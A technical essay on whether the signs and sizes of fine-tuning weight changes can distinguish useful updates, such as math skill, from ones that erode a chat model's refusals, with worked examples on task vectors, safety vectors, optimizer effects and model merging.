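# Can comparing weight changes by sign and size separate behaviours to keep from behaviours to remove?

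## Weight changes, and what the tests are meant to decide

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller and narrower set of examples, usually to teach it a task or a style of answering. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Today's leading language models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines. A model's abilities share one set of weights, so training for one purpose can damage abilities needed for another. Some methods try to repair this damage afterwards by inspecting the weight changes one by one and undoing those that look bad. They judge each change mostly by its sign (whether the weight went up or down) and its size. It is not obvious that sign and size are enough to tell a bad change from a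 good one.

### From gradients to deltas

The weights sit in large matrices, and the model multiplies its internal signals by these matrices layer after layer. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts the desired text on some batch of examples. The gradient of that loss holds one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if this weight alone went up a little. The training program then moves every weight a small step against its gradient,

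θ ← θ − ηg,

where θ is the full list of weights, g the gradient and η the step size, and it repeats this for hundreds or thousands of batches. (Practical optimisers also rescale the steps, weight by weight.)

Subtract the weights before a training run from the weights after it, and the result is the run's parameter delta, again one number per weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the delta from fine-tuning on one task a task vector, and treated it as an object for arithmetic. One adds a scaled copy of it to a model,

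θ_new = θ + λτ,

with τ the task vector and λ a number to tune on held-out data. Take a weight that stood at 0.30 before fine-tuning and at 0.34 after. Its delta entry is 0.04. Adding the task vector to the original model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned 0.34, λ = 0.5 gives 0.32, and λ = −1, which subtracts the task vector, gives 0.26, on the far side of the starting point. An elementwise edit is finer. It sets chosen entries of the delta to zero, which puts those weights back where they started and leaves the rest alone.

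*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) interprets the sign of an entry as the direction along that weight's axis that lowers the loss on the task. This is correct for one small step of plain gradient descent, because the step is the negative gradient times η. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) notes that after one pass over the data, with the whole dataset as a single batch, the task vector exactly equals the scaled negative gradient. After that first step all the weights have moved, so the next gradient is computed at a different point. A finished delta is the sum of many such steps, so the sign of an entry shows only whether that weight ended above or below its starting value while every other weight was moving too.

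Much fine-tuning never updates the full matrices directly. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns its change as a product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, the two factors hold 131,072 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The delta is the product BA, and it has to be inspected as a product because the factors are not unique. Flipping every sign in both B and A, for example, leaves BA unchanged. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compares fine-tuned models on the product for this reason. The entries of BA also depend on one another (at rank 1, each is a row's number times a column's number), so zeroing some of them generally leaves a change that two factors of that size can no longer express.

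### A model that learns mathematics and refuses less

Suppose an engineer takes a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tunes it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The fine-tuned model solves more problems, but it also gives usable answers to some harmful requests that the original model refused, even though nothing in the training data concerned harm. The engineer wants to keep the first change and undo the second. If the original weights are θ₀ and the delta is d, the fine-tuned weights are θ₀ + d. Setting all of d to zero would restore the refusals but lose the improvement in math, so the engineer wants to keep only part of d.

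Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, study exactly this case in Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. The loss of safety is real but does not occur in every model. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on GSM8K and saw refusal weaken clearly in only one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was among the other seven, yet *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety degradation in that model after GSM8K, so the dataset alone does not determine whether safety degrades. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, could increase or reduce the loss of safety, at matched task accuracy, by changing how much each kind of token counts in training. This is somewhat encouraging for the engineer, since it means that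 learning a skill does not weaken refusals by a fixed amount. Separating the skill from the loss of refusals after training, by sorting the entries of d, is a different and probably harder task.

To sort the entries, one needs some record of which way safety lies. This is the safety vector,

s = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned.

The aligned model is θ₀. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) make the unaligned model by fine-tuning the aligned one on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They explain that the version from before safety training won't do, because the usual training methods teach helpfulness and harmlessness together and the difference would mix the two. Wu and colleagues also use harmful fine-tuning, with 1,000 pairs. *LSSF* (2026) gets its vector the same way, and warns that the vector contains a component that impairs general tasks. So s is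 an estimate, pointing from one harmfully fine-tuned model back to θ₀, and another set of harmful examples would give another s.

Engineers hope to split a weight change d into a wanted shift and an unwanted push against safety, which Bhardwaj and colleagues write as d = d_math − λs. Any d fits this equation, for any λ, because d_math can always be defined as d + λs. The equation is informative only if one also claims that the model θ₀ + d_math does the mathematics and keeps its refusals. That claim is about behaviour, and inspecting the weights cannot establish it.

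### The sign test and the magnitude test

The sign test marks entry i as suspect if

dᵢsᵢ < 0,

that is, if fine-tuning pushed the weight one way and the safety vector points the other. Wu and colleagues use "≤ 0", which also catches entries where sᵢ is exactly zero and the test has nothing to go on. The share of weights at which two deltas have opposite signs is their sign conflict rate. One can compute it over all weights or, as *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) does, over what remains after keeping only the largest entries, and the two figures need not agree. The rate has found its way into practical advice. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of model merging (combining several fine-tuned versions of one base model by arithmetic on their weights), tells practitioners to monitor it as an early indicator of trouble.

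The magnitude test goes by absolute size: entry i counts if |dᵢ| exceeds a threshold, or ranks in the top k percent. Which way the rule then cuts depends on the job. In merging, Yadav and colleagues treat small entries as redundant and discard them, keeping by default the largest 20 percent. In safety repair, the large entries are the suspects. Some methods put an importance score in the place of |dᵢ|, commonly Fisher importance, the average squared gradient at a weight:

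Fᵢ = average over harmful requests of (∂ log p(refusal) / ∂θᵢ)².

This estimates how much the model's refusals depend on weight i. Because of the square, it doesn't indicate direction. It also measures something different from |dᵢ|, since a weight can change a lot without the refusals depending on it. Wu and colleagues combine the sign test with Fisher importance and undo a weight change only if its sign conflicts and its score is high.

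The tests can flag different weights, even in a model with only four. Let d = (1, 1, 1, 4) and s = (−1, −1, −1, 1). The sign test flags the first three entries, while a magnitude test with a threshold of 2 flags only the fourth. A rule that requires both therefore flags none.

### Four levels of agreement

The sign test looks for agreement at the level of the single entry. One level up is the whole vector, where the usual measure is cosine similarity,

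cos(d, s) = Σ dᵢsᵢ / (‖d‖ ‖s‖),

with ‖d‖ the length of d, the square root of its summed squares. It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. In the four-weight example the sign conflict rate is 75 percent, and the cosine is +0.11. Three small disagreements lose to one large agreement.

A subspace comparison treats each weight matrix's delta as a map from input directions to output directions, and uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which it acts most strongly. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 measures of how two fine-tuned models relate, including several of the overlap between these directions, such as the overlap between each model's ten strongest. High overlap means that two deltas act in similar subspaces, but their effects can still be opposite. For example,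 d and −d have identical subspaces and a cosine of −1.

At the last level, one runs the model and looks at its outputs. Zhou and colleagues also compare internal activations and gradients on a few sample inputs, which falls between examining weights and examining outputs. Comparing entries, cosines and subspaces is attractive because it needs only the weights and takes little compute, but the engineer's problem concerns the model's outputs.

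Functional conflict belongs to the level of outputs. It is the case in which applying one delta worsens a behaviour that another delta produced, as measured on what the model does. Write R(θ) for the share of harmful requests that the model with weights θ refuses. The running case is then a functional conflict because

R(θ₀ + d) < R(θ₀).

Research on merging uses similar measures. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, divide the merged model's score on a task by the specialised model's score and subtract one, so that zero means no loss. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) uses the term "task arithmetic" for the opposite, desirable outcome, in which adding or removing one task vector changes performance on its own task and leaves performance on the others unchanged.

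Applying the definition to individual entries rather than whole deltas takes some care. Restoring a single weight out of seven billion will usually have no measurable effect, and the effect of restoring a thousand may depend on which other weights are restored with them. A "harmful entry" is therefore shorthand for a member of some set of entries whose joint removal from d brings refusals back.

### What a valid test has to do

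A valid test flags all the entries that do the harm and no others. A false alarm is a flag on an entry that doesn't weaken refusals. The engineer then deletes the entry, and the model may lose a little mathematical ability with no improvement in refusals. A false pass is an entry that weakens refusals, perhaps only in combination with others, but that the test misses, so it stays in the model.

False passes are harder to notice than false alarms. False alarms that matter show up as a lower GSM8K score, which the engineer was going to check anyway. A false pass shows up only if someone tests the edited model with the right harmful requests, and an engineer who assumes a low conflict rate means the model is safe has less reason to run that test.

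Recovered refusals after the edit are also weak evidence that the rule works, because every deletion moves the model part of the way back towards θ₀, which refused. Deleting half the entries of d at random might well restore some refusals too. The test therefore needs a norm-matched control, an edit of the same overall size that ignores the rule under test, and the rule has to restore more refusals than that control does.

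Two edits can change the same number of weights and still differ greatly in size. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) compares weights chosen by importance score with an equal share drawn uniformly from the whole model. This is a natural baseline, but it doesn't ensure that the edits are equally large. In the four-weight example, the largest entry of d accounts for 16 of the 19 units of squared length, while an entry picked at random accounts for 4.75 on average. Choosing weights by magnitude could therefore outperform random choice simply because it changes the model more.

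*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a stricter control when zeroing weights. It sorts the weights in each matrix into ten bins by absolute size, then draws as many random weights from each bin as the targeted set has there. For edits to a delta, the analogous step is to bin by |dᵢ|. When the edit is a whole vector, the control can be a random vector with the same magnitude as the task vector in each layer, as in Ilharco and colleagues' work.

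The edit that the test selects should restore more refusals than a fair random control, with no greater loss in mathematics performance. If a rule that combines sign with importance meets this standard, the improvement may still come entirely from the importance score. Keeping the scores but replacing the signs with random ones would show whether the signs contribute.

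## What the mathematics says an elementwise test can detect

Let L(θ) be a loss for the behaviour the engineer wants to keep: low when the model refuses harmful requests, higher when it complies. Fine-tuning on mathematics moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + d. If d is small, a Taylor expansion gives the effect on L:

L(θ₀ + d) − L(θ₀) ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

Here g is the gradient of L at θ₀, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. The first term is Σ gᵢdᵢ, with one contribution per weight, and the second is ½ Σ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ, with one per pair of weights.

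### Slope and curvature

The sign test can only test the first term. In the second term, a weight paired with itself contributes ½Hᵢᵢdᵢ², which is the same whether dᵢ is positive or negative. The contributions from pairs of different weights depend on whether their two entries in d have the same sign as each other, and don't depend on the safety vector s. Flipping every sign in d leaves the second term unchanged.

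In the first term, entry i raises the loss when gᵢdᵢ > 0. The sign test instead selects entries where dᵢsᵢ < 0. The two conditions pick out the same entries if, for every weight, the safety vector's entry sᵢ has the opposite sign to gᵢ, the corresponding entry of the gradient of L at θ₀.

Whether it does depends on where s came from. Suppose s records safety training that ended at θ₀. Such training reduces the loss until the gradient is small, so g is close to zero at θ₀, and s reflects gradients from earlier in training. The first term is then nearly zero, and the result depends mainly on the curvature. The construction used by Wu, Bhardwaj and their colleagues suits the sign test better, because it starts at θ₀ and fine-tunes on harmful answers. If that fine-tuning were one small step of gradient descent, s would equal η times the gradient of the harmful-answer loss at θ₀. A weight change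 d would then change the log-probability of those answers by about −s·d/η, so a negative dot product would predict more harmful answers.

But the predictor is the dot product, which sums over all entries, and the number of opposite signs is a poor proxy for it. In the earlier four-weight example, three of the four signs conflict but the dot product is +1, so to first order that delta makes harmful answers slightly less likely.

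An engineer who deletes entries needs a slightly different formula. Setting entry i of d to zero changes the loss by

−dᵢ(g + Hd)ᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢdᵢ².

To this order, the vector g + Hd is the gradient at the fine-tuned model θ₀ + d. Each of its entries depends on every other entry of the delta through Hd, so the benefit of deleting one entry changes as the engineer deletes others.

### A model with two weights

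A model small enough to check by hand shows both kinds of error. It has weights w₁ and w₂ and the safety loss

L(w) = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The aligned weights are (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0. The unaligned weights are (0.2, 0.2), where the loss is 0.18. The safety vector is therefore s = (0.3, 0.3).

| Delta from the aligned weights | Entries that the sign test flags | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
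| (−0.3, −0.3), back to the unaligned model | both | 0.18 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | second | 0 |
| (0.3, 0), the same delta after deleting the flagged entry | none | 0.045 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | none | 0.32 |
| (−0.4, −0.4) | both | 0.32 |

The delta (0.3, −0.3) does no harm, because the loss depends only on the sum of the weights and the two changes cancel. But the sign test flags the second entry, and deleting it leaves the first change uncancelled, which raises the loss to 0.045. This false alarm is worse than one that only reduces mathematical ability, because the repair itself damages safety.

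The delta (0.4, 0.4) has the same signs as the safety vector, but it leaves the model with a loss of 0.32, which is worse than the unaligned model's. The weights should add up to 1, but with this delta they add up to 1.8. Both entries of the delta pass the test, yet deleting either one would cut the loss to 0.08.

At the unaligned weights, the gradient of L is (−0.6, −0.6), and the safety vector s points in exactly the opposite direction, as it should. At the aligned weights, the gradient is zero, so the first term of the expansion is zero for every delta and the loss is ½(d₁ + d₂)². This is why the last two rows of the table have equal losses but opposite verdicts.

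If H were diagonal, each weight change would add to the loss independently, and the total would be ½ Σ Hᵢᵢdᵢ². This is the best case for a magnitude test. Near a well-fitted minimum, Fisher importance Fᵢ approximates Hᵢᵢ, so a magnitude test could rank the entries by Fᵢdᵢ² and ignore their signs. Neither |dᵢ| nor Fᵢ would be enough alone. In the two-weight model, the weights interact, and the diagonal formula gives a loss of 0.09 for the harmless delta and 0.16 for the overshooting one, whose true loss is 0.32.

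The example shows only that the signs and sizes of individual entries do not determine the answer. Experiments would have to measure how often real deltas cancel or overshoot like this.

### The conflict rate of unrelated deltas

The sign conflict rate averages the sign test over many weights, so one needs to know what it would be for two deltas that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the entries of d and s are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation r. After scaling, one can write dᵢ = X and sᵢ = rX + √(1 − r²)·Y, with X and Y independent and standard normal. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The sign of dᵢ switches across one line through the origin and the sign of sᵢ across another, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(r). The signs differ in two opposite wedges of that angle, out of a full circle of 2π. Hence

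probability of equal signs = 1 − arccos(r)/π.

This is 50 percent for r = 0 and 53.2 percent for r = 0.1. Unrelated deltas therefore have a conflict rate of 50 percent, so that rate is no evidence that half the weights are in dispute. Only a rate clearly above 50 percent would indicate opposition, and a correlation of −0.1 would raise the conflict rate only from 50 to 53.2 percent. The advice to monitor the rate as an early warning is useful only with this baseline.

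With means near zero, r is close to the cosine between the two deltas, so the formula can be checked against a measured cosine. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two versions of the open language model Qwen3-8B on tasks of different difficulty in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. Their deltas had a cosine of 0.061, for which the formula gives 51.9 percent sign agreement. McClendon measured 51.9 percent over the weights that both versions had changed, and rightly describes this as chance-level agreement.

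McClendon also measured a floor and a ceiling for the cosine. Two random adapters of the same shape had a cosine below 0.0001 in absolute value, so even 0.061 is far above chance. Two checkpoints of a single training run reached about 0.8. At 0.8, the formula still gives opposite signs at about a fifth of the weights, even though both deltas came from the same data and run. During training, the cosine between the two versions rose from 0.002 to 0.103, which raises the expected sign agreement only from 50.1 to 53.3 percent. The sign rate is therefore insensitive to the weak relations that deltas usually have.

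Trimming two related deltas to their largest entries changes how often their signs should agree. Under the same Gaussian assumption with r = 0.1, two entries that are each two standard deviations from zero agree in sign 69 percent of the time, compared with 53.2 percent over all weights. If r = 0, the rate stays at 50 percent after trimming. A conflict rate among the largest entries therefore can't be compared with one over the whole model.

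### The same function in other coordinates

The two-weight model can be rewritten using u = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and v = (w₁ − w₂)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The loss becomes ½(√2·u − 1)², and the model behaves exactly as before. The safety vector is now (0.42, 0) and the harmless delta is (0, 0.42), so neither pair of entries has opposite signs. The "≤ 0" version of the test that Wu and colleagues use would flag both entries, though, since both products are zero. The delta is harmless because it changes only v, which does not affect the loss. The dot product of the two vectors is 0 in both coordinate systems.

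The coordinates in which a language model is stored are partly arbitrary, even if nobody rotates the model before inspecting it. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, carries a vector of numbers for each piece of text from layer to layer. This is called the residual stream, and attention heads and feed-forward blocks read from it and write back to it. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives formulas for changing a transformer's weights without changing its outputs.

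The simplest way to change a transformer's weights without changing its output is to reorder the attention heads in a layer, or the hidden neurons in a feed-forward block, and rearrange the related matrices to match. Within a head, one can also multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix M and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of M, because the head uses only their product. The value and output matrices have the same freedom. In a gated feed-forward block, one can scale up the values that the gate multiplies and scale down the next matrix to compensate. One can also rotate the whole residual stream by an orthogonal matrix, after absorbing the normalisation layers' scale factors into neighbouring weights, as long as every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream rotates with it.

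Architectural details remove some of these freedoms. Rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on a word's position, rules out most choices of M for queries and keys but doesn't affect the value and output matrices. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, for full-rank matrices, the freedom within the heads of each such group consists of one invertible matrix for queries and keys and one for values and outputs. This still leaves a lot of freedom, since for a head of width 128, a single such matrix has 16,384 entries that one can choose almost freely.

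If we apply the same change to the original, fine-tuned and unaligned models, its effect on the deltas determines its effect on the two tests.

| Change that leaves the outputs the same | Sign test | Magnitude test |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering heads or hidden neurons | same verdicts | same verdicts |
| Rescaling one matrix against its partner | same verdicts | verdicts can change |
| Mixing coordinates inside a head | verdicts can change | verdicts can change |
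| Rotating the residual stream | verdicts can change | verdicts can change |

Feed-forward neurons are the best reason to treat the stored axes as meaningful. Each hidden neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so one can reorder the neurons but cannot mix them. But each entry in a feed-forward matrix is indexed by both a neuron and a coordinate of the residual stream, and the residual stream's axes can be rotated. The neuron structure is therefore a better reason to treat all the weights of one neuron as a unit than to judge single entries.

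Importance scores have the same weakness. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rewrites trained models in new coordinates, confirms that their predictions have not changed, and compares the gradients. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. Kim proves that rescaling each head separately in this way can produce any ranking of the heads by gradient size, provided no gradient is zero. In the most striking case, Kim pruned one sentiment classifier in two ways, each time removing 22 heads chosen by gradient rankings in a different coordinate system. The two selections differed in four heads, and the pruned models scored 50.92 and 94.84 percent.

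That gap is the largest of 14 such comparisons. Typical models are only mildly out of balance, since Kim needed factors between 0.837 and 1.077 to equalise paired matrices in eight public models. But even the mildest rescalings changed the rankings. Kim counts diagonal Fisher estimates among the scores that depend on coordinates, so the importance half of a combined sign-and-importance rule has the same problem. A rule that ranks entries only within one head's query matrix would not be affected by this rescaling, because all the gradients in that matrix change by the same factor.

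The first term of the expansion, Σ gᵢdᵢ, is the dot product of the safety loss's actual gradient g and the weight change d. A linear change of coordinates leaves this sum unchanged, because gradients and weight changes transform in opposite ways. If an engineer instead counts the signs of the terms, or keeps only their sizes, the result depends on the coordinates used to write the function.

### Why Adam makes consistent entries large

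Most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimiser or a close relative instead of plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by −η·m/√v. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) splits this step into the sign of m and a size that depends on how much the gradient varies. If σ² is the variance of the gradient and both averages forget at the same rate, the step is

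−η · sign(m) / √(1 + σ²/m²).

*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) interprets the size of Adam's step as a measure of confidence. The step shrinks when noise dominates and approaches its full length η when the gradient is steady, however small the gradient is.

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.001 on every batch, and another has a gradient that alternates between 0.1 and −0.08, averaging 0.01. Under plain gradient descent, the second weight moves ten times as far as the first. Under Adam, the first takes full steps of η and the second takes steps of about 0.11η, so the first weight's delta entry is nine times as large. A magnitude test would therefore keep one and discard the other, even though both lower the loss by almost the same amount per step, 0.001η and 0.0011η. The second weight's steeper average slope makes up for its smaller steps.

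So the size of an entry partly reflects how consistently the batches pushed that weight in one direction. A steady push is less likely to be noise, but its consistency is different from the entry's effect on the task, and even more different from its effect on refusals, which the fine-tuning data never measured. The extreme case is the first step, where Adam, with its usual correction for starting its averages at zero, moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by practically the same amount. The signs of that delta are those of the negative gradient, and its sizes contain no information.

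Training with Adam gives some reason to compare weight changes in the stored coordinates. According to *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026), sign-based updates like Adam's amount to steepest descent under a limit on how far each weight may move along the stored axes. If a model were rotated before training, plain gradient descent would follow the same path in rotated form, while Adam would generally arrive at a different function. The weight changes therefore depend partly on the stored axes. But this dependence comes from the optimiser, and there is no reason for it to match the boundary between mathematics and refusals.

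### How far a delta is a gradient

The sign test treats d and s as gradients, which is exact only after a single full-batch step. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) shows that after further steps of full-batch gradient descent, the model made by adding task vectors differs from a jointly trained one by a term of order η². This term contains the Hessians of the task losses multiplied by accumulated differences between gradients. In the paper's experiments on vision tasks, the first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient norm, and the gradients of the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the first.

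This is fairly strong evidence that a whole task vector can be treated as a rough gradient. It is weaker evidence about individual signs, because a fifth of them could differ even with a cosine of 0.8. The proof also doesn't cover small-batch noise or Adam, and its explicit error bound applies only to feed-forward networks. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) extends the expansion to small batches and finds the same two kinds of term, a sum of gradients and corrections in which a Hessian multiplies an earlier gradient. Shrinking a finished delta by a factor λ therefore differs from training with a learning rate λ times as large, because the smaller learning rate would shrink the corrections by λ², while scaling the delta shrinks them only by λ.

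Training to convergence changes the relation altogether. At the end of training the task gradient is near zero, and *DisTaC* (2025) expands this condition around the starting point to get g + Hτ ≈ 0, where g and H now belong to the task loss. The task vector is then −H⁻¹g, the negative gradient after a correction for curvature, and the correction can reverse signs. The two-weight model can show this too. Give it a mathematics loss which, as a function of the change d, is

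M(d) = −0.3d₁ − 0.03d₂ + d₁² + d₁d₂ + 0.45d₂².

At the start, increasing either weight lowers M, so gradient descent raises both, in agreement with the safety vector. As w₁ rises, the d₁d₂ term makes a higher w₂ increase M, so gradient descent starts to lower w₂. The minimum is at d = (0.3, −0.3), the harmless delta from before. Its second entry is negative even though the initial gradient step raised that weight. The sign test would delete this entry, which would return M from −0.0405 to 0, losing the whole improvement in mathematics, and raise the safety loss to 0.045. The coefficients were chosen to illustrate this effect, but the mechanism needs only two weights that interact.

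If task vectors were true gradients, adding them would match joint training, so comparing merging with joint training tests the gradient view indirectly. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares the two on an encoder that classifies texts such as support tickets, fine-tuned for four epochs with small batches. The prediction, made in advance, was that they would not match. Joint training achieved 120 percent of the gains of four specialised models in one run and 116 percent in another, while averaging the four task vectors achieved 52 percent. With the best scaling factor that did not reduce general accuracy, chosen on the test items, merging reached 75 percent. McClendon found no such gap. Two merged models completed 14.3 and 15.5 percent of the AppWorld tasks, and the jointly trained model completed 16.1 percent. But with 168 tasks and one run per model, that comparison could have missed a considerable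 difference.

### Weight disentanglement

Since neither signs nor sizes settle whether two deltas interfere, it helps to have a condition that would. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard call it weight disentanglement. Take task vectors τ₁ and τ₂, scaling factors α₁ and α₂, and two sets of inputs that do not overlap, one per task. The model is disentangled if

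f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for every input x of the first task,

if the same holds with the roles reversed for the second, and if the outputs on all other inputs are those of the original model. Each vector then changes the model's behaviour on its own inputs and nowhere else. For the engineer, this would mean that adding the mathematics delta leaves every answer to a harmful request exactly as it was. (A harmful request phrased as a word problem falls outside the definition, because it belongs to both sets.)

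The corresponding error measure counts disagreements. For each task, one runs the model with that task's vector alone and with both vectors, and records how often the predictions differ:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ average over inputs x of task t of [1 if f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂), otherwise 0].

With two tasks, ξ runs from 0 to 2. Computing it requires running the model. It does not measure whether the answers are right, so a disentangled model can still be bad at both tasks. In CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, the three researchers found that ξ was low in a small region around the original weights and grew once the scaling factors exceeded 1.

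They also tested a popular explanation, that task vectors add up because fine-tuning is so slight that the model responds linearly to it. The linear version of a model is

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀),

which lives in what mathematicians call the tangent space at θ₀. Putting ordinary task vectors into this formula lowered accuracy considerably, so CLIP's fine-tuning is not linear and its task arithmetic relies on more than the linear part. Training the linear version directly, on the other hand, gave better task vectors. In the smallest model, accuracy after adding eight vectors rose from 71.4 to 76.5 percent. When the researchers subtracted a vector to remove a task, accuracy on that task fell to 10.9 percent instead of 24.0, with accuracy on a control task almost the same. Disentanglement also appears to come from pre-training: with randomly initialised weights, fine-tuning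 a single task reached 48.5 percent, but adding the eight vectors gave 5.5 percent, about what the untrained network scored.

The tangent space is the setting most favourable to an elementwise test, because there a delta's effect on any output is a sum of separate effects, one from each entry. But the sign of an entry's effect depends on the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), which varies with the input x, so the same entry can push towards refusal on one harmful request and towards compliance on another.

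Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that, in the linear regime, a second task vector τ₂ leaves the first task unaffected exactly when it is perpendicular to the gradient at every input x of the first task (τ₂·∇f(x; θ₀) = 0). They prove that this condition holds if the two tasks use separate features inside the network. The same separation makes the corresponding columns of the weight matrices perpendicular, but they warn against treating this by-product as the direct cause of disentanglement.

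Their training method, OrthoReg, nevertheless works through the by-product. It adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change towards being perpendicular to one another. When eight task vectors were added to the largest of three CLIP models, the penalty raised accuracy from 84.07 to 88.23 percent. With fine-tuning restricted to the attention layers, subtracting a vector lowered accuracy on the unwanted task from 24.85 to 14.67 percent, while accuracy on the control task fell by one point. The task vectors also became closer to perpendicular.

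In the supporting proof, Liu and colleagues replace the angle between τ₂ and the gradient with the angle between τ₂ and τ₁, arguing that a task's gradient is roughly aligned with its task vector. The sign test needs the same substitution for each weight, but a rough alignment of whole vectors guarantees little about individual weights. The experiments show that training for perpendicular updates helps, but not that one can sort a finished delta by its angles, let alone its signs. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) reports that the cosine between a task vector and the merged one was uncorrelated with how much the merge improved that task.

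Perpendicular deltas have a cosine of 0, so if their entries are roughly Gaussian, they have opposite signs at about half of the weights. If near-perpendicular deltas interfere least, a successful separation would produce a sign conflict rate of around 50 percent, and an engineer who deleted the conflicting half would be removing entries from a delta that needed no repair.

### Cases with a proof

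In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove theorems about when adding and subtracting task vectors works in one simplified setting. The model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and each task is to choose between two labels based on a pattern in the input. The correlation α between the two tasks' patterns ranges from −1 to 1. To edit the original model, they add the first task vector plus λ times the second.

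If the tasks are unrelated (α = 0) or aligned (α > 0), the combined model provably does both when λ is at least 1 − α plus a small constant, but not too large. If the tasks contradict each other (α < 0), no λ makes it do both. Removing the second task while keeping the first works with a λ of zero or below for unrelated tasks, and with a negative λ in a certain range for contradictory ones. For aligned tasks, a suitable λ exists only if the alignment is weak.

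Li and colleagues tested these cases with a larger image model that had to tell odd from even digits, using colour to vary how similar the tasks were. For unrelated tasks, subtracting 0.6 times the unwanted task's vector (λ = 0.6) reduced accuracy on that task to 50.34 percent, about chance level for a two-way choice, and left accuracy on the other task at 95.02 percent. For aligned tasks, the best λ was 0, meaning no subtraction, so accuracy on the unwanted task stayed at 90.51 percent. For contradictory tasks, accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 4.97 percent, far below chance, so the edited model was usually giving the opposite answer rather than guessing.

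In these experiments, Li and colleagues estimated the relation between tasks from the outputs of the two fine-tuned models, without using the signs of the weight changes. The engineer may well be dealing with the aligned case, because answering a harmful request and solving a word problem both involve doing what the user asks. If the two tasks share enough, no multiple of the safety vector will separate them cleanly.

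The same work gives the only formal guarantee for the magnitude test. In the simplified transformer, a fixed fraction of the rows in the feed-forward delta are large and the rest are much smaller, and the theorems on adding and subtracting still hold after the small rows are deleted. Each row holds all the changes fine-tuning made to one neuron, which fits the earlier point that neurons are a more natural unit than entries. The guarantee covers discarding small rows as redundant, as merging methods do. It does not cover safety repair, which deletes large entries as suspected sources of unwanted behaviour, because the large rows are the ones that perform the task.

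## Methods that sort weight changes by sign and size, and their reported results

Researchers sorted gradients by sign before they applied similar rules to deltas, the total weight changes from a training run. When one network trains on several tasks at once, each task has its own gradient, and two gradients can have opposite signs at the same position. *Just Pick a Sign* (Chen, Ngiam and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that chooses one sign per position at random, favouring the sign with the larger total gradient, and discards the gradients of the other sign. A gradient's sign gives the current slope of one task's loss, while a delta's sign is less informative because it reflects the sum of all the changes in a run.

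### Electing a sign for each weight

TIES-Merging, the method of Yadav and colleagues, merges models in three steps. It trims each task vector by setting all but the largest 20 percent of its entries to zero. Then it elects a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining entries and taking the sign of the sum. Finally, it averages only the entries with the elected sign and adds λ times the result to the base model.

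Suppose three trimmed task vectors have the values 0.05, −0.02 and −0.02 at one weight. Their sum is 0.01, so the elected sign is positive even though two of the three tasks lowered the weight. The merged value is 0.05, while a plain average would be about 0.003. The method is meant to prevent such shrinkage.

The table gives average scores in percent, with settings tuned on held-out data. T0-3B and T5 are language models, and (IA)³ is a fine-tuning method that trains only a few vectors, which rescale the model's internal signals.

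| Base model | Tasks | Separate fine-tuned models | Best earlier merging method | TIES-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
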